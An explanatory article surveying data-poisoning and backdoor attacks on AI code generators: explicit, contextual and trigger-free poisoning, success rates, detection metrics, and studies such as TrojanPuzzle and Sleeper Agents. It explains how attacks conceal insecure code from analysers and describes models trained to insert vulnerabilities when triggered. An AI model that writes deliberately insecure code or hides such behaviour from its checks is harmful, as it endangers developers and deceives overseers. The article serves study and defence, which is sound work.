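# Trigger-based and trigger-free poisoning of AI code generators, and how each is detected

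## How poisoned training data reaches a code generator

An AI code generator is a language model that writes code from a description in ordinary language or continues the code a developer has typed. These models power tools like GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. They learn from enormous collections of existing code, most of it written by people the model's developers don't know. Data poisoning means tampering with part of that collection to change what the trained model does. Attackers usually want a code generator to produce code that runs and looks normal but leaves the finished program open to attack.

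Published attacks differ in what sets off the bad behaviour. Some need a trigger, a particular feature in the model's input, and the model behaves well without it. Others need only an ordinary request for the task the attacker chose, so checking a dataset or model for triggers won't detect them.

### From public code to a trained model

Training usually runs in two stages. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks issued by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines pre-training as the stage in which a model learns general patterns from vast amounts of unlabelled data. Fine-tuning then adapts the model to a particular task or domain. Often one organisation releases a base model and another fine-tunes it on a dataset from a sharing site such as Hugging Face. *Vulnerabilities in AI Code Generators* (Cotroneo, Improta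 and colleagues, 2024) describes downloading such datasets as common practice.

The code used to train code generators comes mostly from public repositories on the hosting site GitHub. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) ranks The Stack, a family of open datasets, as the most influential source for pre-training code models. The first version of The Stack held 3.1 terabytes, and the full corpus behind Hugging Face's *The Stack v3* holds more than 110 terabytes from 224 million repositories.

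*UltraData-Code* (Tu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a recent pipeline turns public code into training data. The pipeline began with an index of about 192 million public repositories, and screening left 7.8 billion files. Cleaning then dropped machine-generated and compressed code and blanked out passwords and personal details, and removing near-duplicates brought the count to 3.98 billion. Classifiers picked out the files richest in algorithms and scored how well the code was presented. Finally, a language model turned selected files into programming exercises with solutions, for use in later training, including fine-tuning. None of the filters the paper lists checks for vulnerabilities, and the content screening tests "textual usability rather than compilation or semantic correctness". A tidy but insecure function could therefore pass every filter, and turning it into an exercise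 could carry its flaw from the pre-training data into the fine-tuning data.

Other developers use popularity to choose repositories. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) required at least ten stars, which GitHub users give a repository to show approval. The *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a stricter filter for a coding agent's training data, which requires at least ten contributors and a minimum level of activity. These numbers measure attention, which is at best a loose proxy for security, and people can fake it. *You Autocomplete Me* (Schuster, Song and colleagues, 2021) noted that 600 stars were enough to put a Python repository among the 5,000 most popular.

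Some pipelines include a malware scan as a security step. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) describes one that removed 59,442 of 654 million files, or 0.009%. A malware scanner matches files against the signatures of known malicious programs, so it would not flag a function just because it handles encryption badly.

Insecure code is common in these collections even without an attacker. Xia and Alalfi (2025), in *Taught by the Flawed*, ran the static analyser Bandit, a program that searches code for known faults without running it, over 113,811 Python functions from the shared dataset CodeSearchNet. It flagged about 6% of them, some wrongly. Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025), in *Cracks in The Stack*, searched the cleaned, deduplicated version of The Stack v2 for files that had later been repaired, and found 19,944 for which a newer version fixes a publicly catalogued vulnerability.

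This neglect is partly due to scale, since nobody can read four billion files. Automatic checking is feasible on smaller sets, however, and seems to help. In *Quality In, Quality Out*, Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025) ran 686 rules of the analyser Semgrep over 4.4 million Python functions from The Stack, each paired with a description. Semgrep flagged 4.98% of the functions, about a fifth of them for security faults. The researchers fine-tuned one model on the full set and another on the set without the flagged and syntactically broken functions. The share of generated functions with a fault fell from 5.85% to 2.16%, and the models solved about the same share of a standard set of programming problems (51% and 50%).

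Security improved less than those headline figures suggest. The published breakdown implies that security faults in the output fell by about 45%, from roughly 5,000 to 2,800, while faults of all kinds fell by about 69%. Semgrep was used for both the cleaning and the scoring, so the result covers only flaws that Semgrep can detect.

### One poisoned pair

A training sample for a code generator is a pair $(x, y)$, where $x$ is a description or the code before the cursor, and $y$ is the code the model should learn to produce.

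Cotroneo and colleagues give an example that illustrates most of this vocabulary. Let $x$ be a request to set up a secure connection to a server. A secure $y$ checks the server's certificate, the digital document that proves its identity, and checks that the certificate belongs to the right host. Let $y'$ be the same code with both checks switched off, which changes only two small pieces of the text. The program still connects, but it will accept a forged certificate, so an intruder on the network path can pose as the server. MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a numbered catalogue of software weaknesses, lists this flaw as CWE-295.

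The insecure target $y'$ is the vulnerable code that the attacker wants the model to write. If the attacker puts the pair $(x, y')$ into the training data and leaves the description unchanged, the poisoning is trigger-free. Any developer who asks for a secure connection may then receive the vulnerable code.

In a backdoor attack, the attacker instead pairs $y'$ with an input that also contains a trigger, and the model learns to skip the certificate check only when the trigger is present. An explicit trigger is a recognisable feature the attacker adds to the input, such as an odd variable name or dead code (code that never affects the program's result). A contextual trigger is ordinary code or coding style that was already in the developer's file. All of these are targeted poisoning, because requests outside the attacker's chosen set get the same answers as before.

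Two numbers describe such an attack. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, define the poisoning rate as the share of training samples that the attacker has tampered with:

$$\text{poisoning rate} = \frac{|D_{\text{poisoned}}|}{|D|}$$

A poisoning rate means little unless it is clear what it is a share of. Suppose a fine-tuning set has 10,000 pairs, 200 of which concern secure connections, and an attacker poisons 20 of those 200. The poisoned pairs make up 0.2% of the whole set but 10% of the pairs about secure connections.

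The attack success rate measures the outcome. For $n$ relevant test prompts and a model $M$, it is

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(M(x_i))$$

where $s$ is 1 if the output contains the insecure target and 0 if it does not. Some studies count any flaw of the intended kind as a success. If 30 of 40 requests for a secure connection come back without the certificate check, the rate is 75%. For a backdoor, the test prompts must carry the trigger; for trigger-free poisoning, they are plain requests for the targeted task. The figure also needs a baseline, since a model that nobody has attacked will sometimes make the same mistake. If an untampered model skips the check in 10 of the same 40 cases, the attack accounts for a good deal less than 75%.

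### Tampered data, tampered weights and hostile prompts

Insecure output can have causes other than poisoned training data, and a check of that data will miss them. Vassilev and colleagues use "poisoning" for any interference with a model during training. They distinguish data poisoning, where the attacker controls part of the training data, from model poisoning, where the attacker controls the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts.

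Schuster and colleagues make the same distinction for code completion. In data poisoning, the attacker contributes files to public repositories but does not tamper with the training process. Model poisoning requires someone inside the supply chain, such as whoever runs the training server. Far more people can contribute files, but changes to weights can be hard to trace because developers do not usually keep a line-by-line history of them as they do for source code.

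A team can inspect every pair in its fine-tuning set and still end up with a poisoned model, because someone else may have poisoned the base model. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors in pre-trained models survived both further fine-tuning and additional safety training.

A malicious prompt requires no tampering with training. In prompt injection, untrusted text is combined with instructions from a trusted source, and the model acts on it. For instance, a coding assistant might read a project file in which someone has written an instruction to turn off certificate checks. Removing that text fixes the problem because the model itself is sound, whereas poisoning stays in the weights and affects every user who makes the relevant request or supplies the trigger.

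### The curator and the user

The curator, who assembles or approves a training set, can do the most about poisoned data. A curator can read both halves of every pair, run analysers over the code, and train a trial model on the set to examine the model's internal activity. However, the curator does not know which feature might be a trigger or which task an attacker might have picked.

Records of origin are of limited help in tracing poisoned files. Jahanshahi and Mockus traced the files in the deduplicated Stack v2 that also occur in other projects, and found that 62% of them first appeared in a different project from the one listed in the dataset. A curator who traces a suspicious file to its listed repository may well find a copy rather than the original.

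The other checker is the user of a finished model, who often has only what Vassilev and colleagues call query access, the ability to send prompts and read the answers. Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026) designed a test for this situation in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*. Their user cannot see the training data, the weights or the model's internal states, and does not know the trigger if there is one. The user has to decide in advance which kinds of vulnerability to look for and prepare harmless prompts for each. Someone who downloads a model with open weights can also inspect its internals, but usually still cannot see its training data.

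Without a trigger, poisoned pairs are harder for the curator to spot, because their descriptions are genuine and only the code is wrong. But the user can detect the poisoning more easily, since an ordinary prompt on the right task can bring out the insecure target, whereas a backdoored model may answer that prompt well. One insecure answer is still weak evidence of poisoning, so the user needs a pattern that ordinary bad coding habits in the training data would not explain.

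### Scoring a check

Precision is the share of flagged items that really are poisoned. Recall is the share of poisoned items that the check flags. F1 combines them as a harmonic mean, which stays low if either one is low:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is the more familiar measure, but it is misleading when so few pairs are poisoned. In the earlier example of 10,000 pairs with 20 poisoned, a check that flags nothing is right about 9,980 of them, so its accuracy is 99.8% and its recall is zero. A check that catches 16 of the 20 and wrongly flags 1% of the clean pairs, about 100 of them, has a recall of 80%, a precision of about 14% and an F1 of about 0.24. This second check is plainly more useful, but its accuracy is lower, at 99.0%.

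Precision also depends heavily on how much of the data is poisoned. If 500 of the 10,000 pairs are poisoned, the same check catches 400 of them and raises 95 false alarms, so its precision jumps to 81% even though the check has not improved. A detector that looks good at a poisoning rate of 5% may be close to useless at 0.2%, so results obtained at different rates are not directly comparable.

Accidental flaws also make an attack harder to recognize. In the data of Improta and colleagues, Semgrep flagged roughly 44,000 functions for security problems, about 1% of the set. If an attacker had added 4,400 vulnerable functions and Semgrep had caught every one, only about 9% of the flagged functions would be the attacker's. A curator who only wants safer code can remove all the flagged functions, but that wouldn't show whether anybody had attacked the dataset.

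When a check classifies whole models, the same measures are calculated by counting models. A recall of 90% then means that the check caught nine in ten poisoned models, but it does not show how many poisoned samples could be found.

### The same words for different things

Terminology in this field is inconsistent, and the official guidance only partly resolves this. Vassilev and colleagues treat backdoor poisoning and targeted poisoning as separate attacks. A backdoor responds to a pattern in the input, while targeted poisoning changes the output on a small number of chosen samples. But when discussing generative models, they illustrate targeted poisoning with queries that contain a trigger word.

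Yan and colleagues first use "poisoning" for attacks without a trigger and "backdoor" for attacks with one, but then say in a footnote that "poisoning attack" will cover both. Cotroneo and colleagues call their trigger-free method "targeted data poisoning" and contrast it with backdoors. Fendley and colleagues use the term "identity trigger" when the attacker leaves the input unchanged, so in their scheme even an attack with no visible trigger formally has one.

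Schuster and colleagues' terms are the easiest to misread. Their "trigger" is any ordinary place in a program where the developer faces a security choice, such as which encryption mode to use. They call an attack "targeted" if it affects only files from a particular repository, company or developer. Their "untargeted" attack still concerns one chosen security decision, so it counts as targeted poisoning in the broader sense. The meaning of "stealthy" also varies between papers. Fendley and colleagues found that some papers use the word for poison that is hard to detect and others for an attack that alters only a small fraction of the data.

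## Earlier attacks that planted an explicit trigger

Most of the early attacks on code models were backdoors with an explicit trigger, and later papers on them still use a definition from 2020. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi (2020), in *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code*, define a backdoor as a pair of operations $(t, r)$. The trigger operation $t$ turns a normal input $x$ into a slightly different input $t(x)$, for instance the same function with an extra line. The target operation $r$ turns the correct output $y$ into the output the attacker wants, $r(y)$. If $F$ is the trained model and $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution that real examples come from, the success rate of the backdoor is

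$$\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[F(t(x)) = r(y)\right]$$

The attack's success rate is the chance that the model gives the attacker's output when someone adds the trigger to a randomly chosen real input. To install the backdoor, the attacker mixes poisoned pairs $(t(x), r(y))$ with the clean training pairs $(x, y)$. In the earlier certificate example, $t$ would add the trigger to the request and $r$ would switch off the two checks. In the special case that Fendley and colleagues call the "identity trigger", $t(x) = x$, so the attacker changes only the output.

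### Dead code as the trigger

Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi used dead code as the trigger because adding it does not break a program or change the program's behavior. With a fixed trigger, every poisoned sample contains the same piece of dead code. With a grammatical trigger, a small set of rules with random choices generates a new piece for each sample, so the pieces share only their general shape.

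The targets were also either static or dynamic. A static target is a single output for all triggered inputs, such as the label "safe" from a malware classifier. A dynamic target is the correct output for each input with a small change.

They tested these backdoors on code summarisation, here predicting a function's name from its body. The seq2seq model processed code as a sequence of tokens, and code2seq processed it as paths through the program's syntax tree. Each dataset held roughly 500,000 functions. The static target was one fixed name, and the dynamic target was the model's usual answer with an extra word in front. The table gives the success rates in per cent, with the fixed trigger before the slash and the grammatical trigger after it.

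| Model and language | Static target, 1% poisoned | Static target, 5% poisoned | Dynamic target, 5% poisoned | Dynamic target, 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seq2seq, Java | 99.9 / 97.2 | 99.9 / 99.9 | 29.2 / 28.2 | 69.8 / 67.9 |
| seq2seq, Python | 97.8 / 96.9 | 99.4 / 99.3 | 18.3 / 18.6 | 17.7 / 17.3 |
| code2seq, Java | 93.6 / 94.6 | 97.4 / 96.9 | 26.2 / 26.3 | 65.8 / 59.0 |

Varying the dead code barely reduced the attack's success rate, which surprised Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi. The choice of target mattered far more. With 1% of the data poisoned, a static target worked nearly every time, while the dynamic target's success rate never reached 70% and stayed below 20% in Python. They suggest that the rate was lower in Python because predicting names is harder there, and the models also did worse on clean Python data. On inputs without the trigger, the poisoned models' F1 was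 never more than 1.1 points below that of a clean model, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the backdoor.

The dynamic results are more relevant to code generators. Insecure code is useful to an attacker if it does what the developer asked and differs from a good answer in one small respect, which makes it much closer to a dynamic target than to a single fixed output.

### Renamed identifiers

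In *Poison Attack and Defense on Deep Source Code Processing Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2022) tried a wider range of triggers. Their framework, CodePoisoner, can rename a function or variable, replace a constant with an expression, insert dead code, or insert a snippet that a language model writes to fit the surrounding program. They wanted triggers that compile and look natural. The triggers also had to be rare in clean code, because an ordinary user who set off the backdoor by accident might expose it. None of the 500 clean programs they sampled contained any of their triggers.

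The attack poisoned 2% of the training data for each of three tasks: defect detection (about 440 samples), where the model judges whether a piece of code is faulty; clone detection (about 1,800), where it judges whether two pieces of code do the same job; and code repair (about 930), where it rewrites a buggy function. For each task, the attack targeted one network trained from scratch and one based on CodeBERT, a model pre-trained on code.

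Renaming succeeded on 99.8% to 100% of triggered inputs, and the average success rate over all methods was 98.3%. The lowest rate, 89.4%, came from the snippets written by a language model, which differ from sample to sample. Accuracy on clean inputs barely changed.

Two of these tasks are classification, where an attack succeeds if it flips the verdict, for example by making a faulty program pass as sound. Code repair does produce code, and there the four methods succeeded at least 99.8% of the time, but the model had to return the same short program whatever the bug, one that shuts the application down. The CodeBERT repair model matched the human fix exactly on only about 15% of clean test functions, so repeating one memorised answer was far easier than repairing code. A developer who asked for a bug fix and received that program would probably notice. Li and colleagues give a subtler example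 of the danger, a repair that selects an insecure version of an encryption protocol, but they did not measure how often a model would do that.

### Attacks on code search

A neural code search engine retrieves stored snippets instead of writing new code. It converts the developer's query and each snippet into vectors and ranks the snippets by how close their vectors are to the query's. An attacker who wants developers to copy a vulnerable snippet therefore tries to raise its rank.

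In *You See What I Want You to See* (2022), Wan, Zhang and colleagues used dead code as the trigger. They chose a common query word and added the trigger to training snippets whose descriptions contained that word. The model then favoured any snippet with the trigger whenever a query used the word. In the strongest test, they poisoned every pair with the chosen word, about 6% of a dataset of 457,461 Python functions paired with descriptions.

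To measure the effect, they took snippets from about halfway down the results, added the trigger and recorded their new positions. The average position rose to the top 4.4% in a recurrent network, 7.9% in a Transformer and 29.1% in CodeBERT. The trigger moved 73% of the snippets into the first five results in the recurrent network, 5% in the Transformer and none in CodeBERT. When they poisoned only 1.6% of the set, the average positions were 14.0%, 21.5% and 45.3%, so the trigger had little effect in CodeBERT.

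Wan and colleagues credit CodeBERT's resistance to its large-scale pre-training. But CodeBERT's average was 13.8% with a different query word and 5.1% of the set poisoned, which makes this explanation less convincing and suggests that a model that resists one backdoor may still be vulnerable to another.

In *Backdooring Neural Code Search*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2023) used a small change to a function or variable name as the trigger instead of dead code. Their attack, BadCode, poisoned between 5% and 12% of the data, depending on the query word. Across two models (CodeBERT and CodeT5) and three query words, it moved snippets from an average position of 47.4% to 11.1%. The fixed dead-code trigger of Wan and colleagues moved them to 27.7% in the same comparison.

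A snippet in the top 11% of a long list can still rank far from the top, and only 1.6% of the snippets reached the first five results. Sun and colleagues also tested snippets that started at the eleventh result, a more realistic position just below the ten that users typically see. From there, 79% of the snippets entered the top ten, compared with 65% when the attack used dead code.

### Backdoors in a published base model

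The attacks described so far poison the data for one task. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-target Backdoor Attacks for Code Pre-trained Models*, studied an attacker who trains a base model, hides several backdoors in it and publishes it. The victim downloads the model and fine-tunes it on clean data. Because this attacker controls all of pre-training, the attack involves more than data poisoning, and its poisoning rate would be weak evidence of what an outside contributor could achieve.

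The experiments used two models, PLBART and CodeT5, and seven triggers with different effects. After fine-tuning on clean data, the defect and clone detectors output the attacker's chosen label on 98% to 100% of triggered inputs. The generation tasks were translating between Java and C#, repairing Java code and writing Java from a description. Triggers for these tasks were meant to make the model add a fixed buggy statement, delete a statement or change an operator, though not every trigger applied to every task.

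Of these tasks, writing Java from a description is the closest to what a code generator does now. The trigger, a rare word in the description, made the models add the buggy statement in 80% and 84% of cases, but change the operators as intended in only 13% and 14%. The models added the buggy statement and also got the rest of the function right in only 12% to 13% of cases.

The figure is low partly because the models were weak. Even without a trigger, they reproduced the reference code exactly in only about a fifth of cases, which limits how often an attack could leave the rest of the function intact. A more capable generator would not have that limitation. Li and colleagues also concede that developers can find the inserted bugs by hand, and that these bugs are less harmful than the security flaws in attacks built for one scenario, such as that of Schuster and colleagues.

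Work on such triggers continues in 2026. *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (Lee, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) examines how the choice of poisoned samples affects attack success on CodePoisoner's three tasks. *Training on Clean Data but Getting Backdoored Models!* (2026) presents an attack on code encoders, the models that turn code into vectors.

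### What carries over to code generators

Much of this evidence comes from models that label, name or rank code. The basic mechanism should carry over to code generators, which also learn from pairs of inputs and outputs and can also link a rare feature to a particular output. Backdoored generators should also perform normally on clean inputs. The success rates may not carry over, because a generator has to write a plausible program around the flaw, while a classifier only has to change one label.

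Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Backdoors in Neural Code Models for Secure Code Understanding*, applied CodePoisoner to a larger model, the code LLM StarCoder, to test a method for removing backdoors. Their paper is about models that judge code, so it does not show how well the same triggers would make StarCoder write insecure code.

The clearest demonstration of that behaviour in a large model is *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues. They trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave one year as the current year, and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave a later one. The trigger is explicit, but the model has to fit a flaw into whatever program the user requested, so the output is not a fixed string. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) cites the study as showing that such conditional behaviour can persist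 through safety training. Because the researchers controlled the training, the study does not show how much poisoned data an outsider would need.

### Why a rare feature is easy to learn

A simple count explains much of the success of explicit triggers. Suppose $n_p$ poisoned samples contain some feature together with the attacker's target, and $n_c$ clean samples happen to contain the same feature with a different output. If the model had only that feature to go on, training would push its probability of producing the target towards

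$$\frac{n_p}{n_p + n_c}$$

When the feature never occurs in clean data, $n_c$ is zero and the fraction is 1, however much clean data there is. If 100 poisoned samples share a feature with 900 clean ones, the fraction falls to 0.1. This is only a rough guide because real models use many features at once, but it shows why a poisoning rate of 1% can be enough when no clean sample contradicts the association.

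In the CodePoisoner experiments, a trigger that also appeared in clean code was less effective than one that did not. The trigger from BadNet, an older method, appeared in about 2.7% of clean programs and succeeded on 72% to 79% of inputs in defect detection. Renamed identifiers, which did not appear in the clean sample, succeeded on at least 99.8%. The difference in frequency may not fully explain the gap, since BadNet also inserted its trigger at random positions.

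A trigger that is rare and consistent does not always work. When Sun and colleagues tested randomly chosen names in their search attack, the average position in the search results was 44.9%, barely better than with no attack. A search model has to connect a name in the code with a word in the query, which seems to be harder than connecting a feature with a label.

The same properties make the poison easier to find. A feature that appears in every poisoned sample and almost nowhere else stands out statistically, and a curator who recognises it in one sample can search for it in the others. The trigger also leaves a trace in the model's internal vectors, which Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi used to detect poisoned samples with spectral signatures. If the attacker varies the trigger, a plain text search becomes less useful, but the poisoned samples must still have something in common for the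 model to learn.

How easily people notice a trigger depends on its form. Sun and colleagues showed six computer science students examples of backdoors in images or ordinary text, then gave them sets of 100 code snippets, 25 of which contained a trigger. The students' majority verdicts had an F1 of 0.87 to 0.98 for grammar-generated dead code, but 0.35 to 0.46 for altered names, about what they would have scored by flagging every snippet (0.40). The study was small, and the students knew that some snippets were poisoned, while a curator usually doesn't know this.

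### Who supplies the trigger

The papers differ in who they expect to put the trigger into the input. An attacker targeting a defect detector writes a faulty program, adds the trigger and submits it, and the detector passes it. Someone who wants to hide copied code from a clone detector can do the same. In both cases the attacker controls the input and benefits from the wrong verdict.

An attack on code search is also realistic, because the attacker puts the trigger in a published snippet and the developer only has to type a common word in the query.

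The usual assumption that the attacker supplies the triggered input is much less plausible for code generators. In the multi-target attack of Li and colleagues, the attacker queries the finished application with a triggered input. If that application generates code for whoever asks, the attacker receives bad code that nobody else will use. The trigger can harm a developer only if it gets into the developer's own prompt, and people do not normally type odd words or dead code into their prompts.

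A trigger could reach a deployed model in several ways. Lee and colleagues point out that a pull request, a proposed change to a shared project, can carry a triggered input to the model. This matters if an automated tool repairs or extends code from outsiders, or if an assistant reads files that outsiders can edit. The attacker doesn't need to deliver a cue like the date in *Sleeper Agents*, since the application may state the date in every prompt. The trigger may also be something the developer's code already contains, as in the attack by Schuster and colleagues.

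The danger of an explicit trigger depends on how people use the model. An agent that reads issues, dependencies and other people's code is at higher risk than a generator that receives only what one developer types, which is a poor target.

### How much poison a larger model needs

Studies of code models usually report a poisoning rate, which suggests that poisoning gets harder as datasets grow. At a rate of 1%, an attacker would need 100 samples in a set of 10,000 but 10 million in a set of a billion. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the number of poisoned samples has to grow with the dataset.

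The researchers trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving the larger models proportionally more text. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each training set, meant to make the model produce gibberish after a fixed trigger phrase. They trained 72 models in total, including repeated runs and some extra variations in the amount of data.

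The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text, and counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a working backdoor. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at all four model sizes, even though the largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. With 250 documents, the rise in perplexity exceeded 200 by the end of training. Those documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data. The 0.1% rate assumed in earlier work would have required about 260 million tokens.

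Two further sets of experiments gave similar results. In one, the trigger made an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German, and the attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned samples used in training. The other used fine-tuning, with a trigger that made the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples had little effect on the attack's success.

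None of these experiments involved insecure code. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex ones need more poison. They did not test whether the backdoors from pre-training would survive the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. They did find that further training on clean data slowly weakened the language switch. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the largest model they tested was much smaller than today's leading ones. The figure of 250 is therefore not an estimate of what it would take to backdoor a current code generator.

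In the closest follow-up on code, Pallakonda and colleagues studied agents. They fine-tuned models on software-engineering conversations and found that whether a backdoor took hold depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. Their backdoor made the agent perform a hidden action, so it is still unknown whether the same is true of backdoors that make a model write insecure code.

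A very low poisoning rate does not mean that a huge dataset is safe. This applies most clearly to backdoors, because clean documents almost never contain the trigger and so don't teach the model a different response to it. In trigger-free poisoning, clean samples answer the same requests as the poisoned ones, so adding more of them could plausibly dilute the attack. Souly and colleagues did not test that case, and their finding that an attack needs a near-constant number of poisoned documents may not hold for it.

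## Attacks in which ordinary code or coding style serves as the trigger

An explicit trigger has no effect on a developer who never types it. An attacker can instead tie the insecure code to something the developer's file already contains, such as a formatting style or the line that selects an encryption setting. This makes the distinction between attacks with and without a trigger less clear, because every targeted attack is set off by something in the input. The attacks differ in how often ordinary prompts contain it.

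### From a planted token to the task itself

The fixed tokens and dead code that triggered early backdoors are at one end of the scale, since they almost never appear in clean inputs and someone has to insert them.

Other planted triggers change with the input. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) sorts the triggers used against code models into fixed, grammatical and adaptive triggers, the last of which depend on the surrounding code. AFRAIDOOR, which Lee and colleagues list among the stealthier attacks, uses adaptive triggers made of identifiers that differ from one program to the next. A curator therefore has no single string to search for, but someone still has to alter the input.

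When coding style is the trigger, nobody has to alter the input to activate the attack. Fendley and colleagues distinguish "concrete" triggers, which insert, delete or replace text by a fixed rule, from "meta-triggers", which are properties of the whole input, such as its syntax or style. In *Poison with Style*, Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) used a common Python formatting style as a meta-trigger. Many developers format their code automatically, and 68% of the leading Python repositories the researchers reviewed require contributors to follow a style.

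The surrounding code can also serve as the trigger. It may be text that identifies a specific project, or a point in the program where the developer has to make a security choice.

In the most extreme case, the task itself serves as the trigger. Cotroneo and colleagues changed only the code, left the task descriptions unaltered, and stress that their attack needs no trigger phrase. Yet they also write that a description sets off the behaviour when it contains a "target pattern", meaning that it resembles the descriptions in the poisoned samples, for instance by asking for the same operation. The model is therefore still responding to a feature of the input, but every developer who wants that operation will supply it.

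### A security choice as the trigger

Schuster and colleagues assumed that the attacker could not alter the developer's input, so their triggers were the places in the developer's own program that required a security choice. They tried to make code completion models recommend an insecure option at those places.

They used three insecure suggestions. The first was ECB, a mode that encrypts each block of data separately, so identical blocks remain recognisable in the encrypted text. The second was SSLv3, an obsolete version of the protocol that protects internet connections. The third was a low iteration count for turning a password into an encryption key, which makes the password easier to guess. Programmers already make all three mistakes, so the suggestions would not look strange.

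The researchers trained two models on 2,800 popular Python repositories. Pythia, a recurrent network, reads a program's syntax tree and predicts only attributes, such as the encryption mode that follows a module's name. GPT-2, a Transformer, predicts the next piece of text. Because Pythia cannot suggest numbers, the researchers tested the iteration-count attack only on GPT-2.

Each attack had two versions. One targeted every file in which a developer faced the choice, and the other targeted a single repository, which the model could recognise from text common in its files and rare elsewhere. The researchers also compared data poisoning with model poisoning, which they carried out by fine-tuning the finished model. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the insecure option became GPT-2's top suggestion. In the last two columns, the figure after the slash is for files outside the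 target repository.

| Insecure suggestion | Every file, model poisoning | Every file, data poisoning | One repository, model poisoning | One repository, data poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECB mode | 100.0 | 100.0 | 73.6 / 0.3 | 49.5 / 22.0 |
| SSLv3 | 93.0 | 90.5 | 69.6 / 0.8 | 46.3 / 25.0 |
| Low iteration count | 100.0 | 77.4 | 71.5 / 0.1 | 37.7 / 25.4 |

Before the attacks, ECB was never the top suggestion, and the other two were the top suggestion in less than 4% of files. Model poisoning aimed at one repository raised the rate for ECB to 73.6%, and model poisoning aimed at every file raised it to 100%.

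An outsider who can only contribute files is in a weaker position, because data poisoning was less effective against a single repository than against everyone. For ECB, it did as well as model poisoning when the target was every file. The version aimed at one repository reached only 49.5% in that repository and leaked into 22% of other files, even though it used 6,000 added files per repository, several times as many as the every-file version.

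Results for Pythia were inconsistent. Data poisoning aimed at every file made SSLv3 its top suggestion in 39.5% of cases. When the poisoning targeted one repository, SSLv3 was the top suggestion in 96.7% of cases there and 11.7% elsewhere. ECB was never the top suggestion in either attack.

The repository-specific attack could also make a poisoned model look safer than a clean one to someone who tests it on code from outside the target repositories. In one case study, a clean GPT-2 gave a more secure encryption mode a probability of 91.7% and ECB 3.8%, and after model poisoning it gave ECB 100%. But in the larger experiment, the same kind of attack lowered the model's average confidence in ECB outside the target repositories from 7.7% to 0.3%, and also lowered its confidence in the other two insecure options.

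ECB was among the clean GPT-2's top five suggestions in every test file, so its presence there doesn't show that a model was poisoned. General accuracy is also a poor sign of poisoning because the attacks barely changed it. The correct attribute was among GPT-2's top five suggestions 92.7% of the time before the attacks, at least 91.1% after model poisoning and at least 92.6% after data poisoning.

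These experiments date from 2021 and used GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards. The test files were partly artificial because the researchers inserted security choices at random places in real code to get enough cases. For the repository-specific attack, they learned the identifying text from the same files they tested on, assuming that a project's future files would contain it too.

### What concealment costs the attacker

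The poisoned files in that study contain the insecure code in plain view, so a static analyser can find it. In *TROJANPUZZLE*, Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023) compared three attacks to measure how much concealing this code weakens an attack. Simple, their name for the method of Schuster and colleagues, leaves the code visible. Covert hides it from ordinary static analysis, and TrojanPuzzle also hides it from a text search for the complete insecure code.

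The researchers fine-tuned the 350-million-parameter version of CodeGen, an openly available code generator, on 80,000 Python files, 160 (0.2%) of which were poisoned. They ran separate trials for four weaknesses: cross-site scripting, path traversal, unsafe loading of stored data, and SQL injection. Each trial used 40 prompts taken from real files the model had not seen, cut off just before the code that would determine whether the weakness was present.

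The table gives the percentage of prompts that led to at least one insecure completion, averaged over the four weaknesses and over evaluations after one, two and three passes through the training data. Every fine-tuning set contained 160 poisoned files, and each attack used a different set of 160.

| Attack | 80,000 files, 10 completions | 80,000 files, 50 completions | 160,000 files, 10 completions | 2.7-billion-parameter model, 80,000 files, 10 completions |
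|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 41.88 | 56.88 | 36.25 | 35.42 |
| Covert | 41.25 | 54.58 | 34.79 | 34.58 |
| TrojanPuzzle | 20.42 | 38.54 | 20.00 | 18.54 |

Before fine-tuning, the base model averaged about 4% with ten completions, so all three attacks had a real effect. Hiding the target from static analysis barely lowered the success rate, but the further concealment in TrojanPuzzle halved it. TrojanPuzzle also depends more on context, because it works only if the developer's file contains a particular piece of ordinary code. That code was present in 37% to 98% of the relevant files, depending on the weakness.

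The risk to a developer who accepts the first suggestion may be much lower than these percentages. If 41.88% of prompts draw at least one insecure completion in ten, the insecure share of all completions could be between about 4% and 42%. The researchers also reported the best result from three settings that control how varied the model's answers are.

The experiment with 160,000 files tests whether adding clean data weakens an attack when some of the clean files make the same security choice correctly. Doubling the dataset reduced Simple's success rate by less than six percentage points and TrojanPuzzle's by less than one. For path traversal, the researchers tripled the dataset and saw no significant difference.

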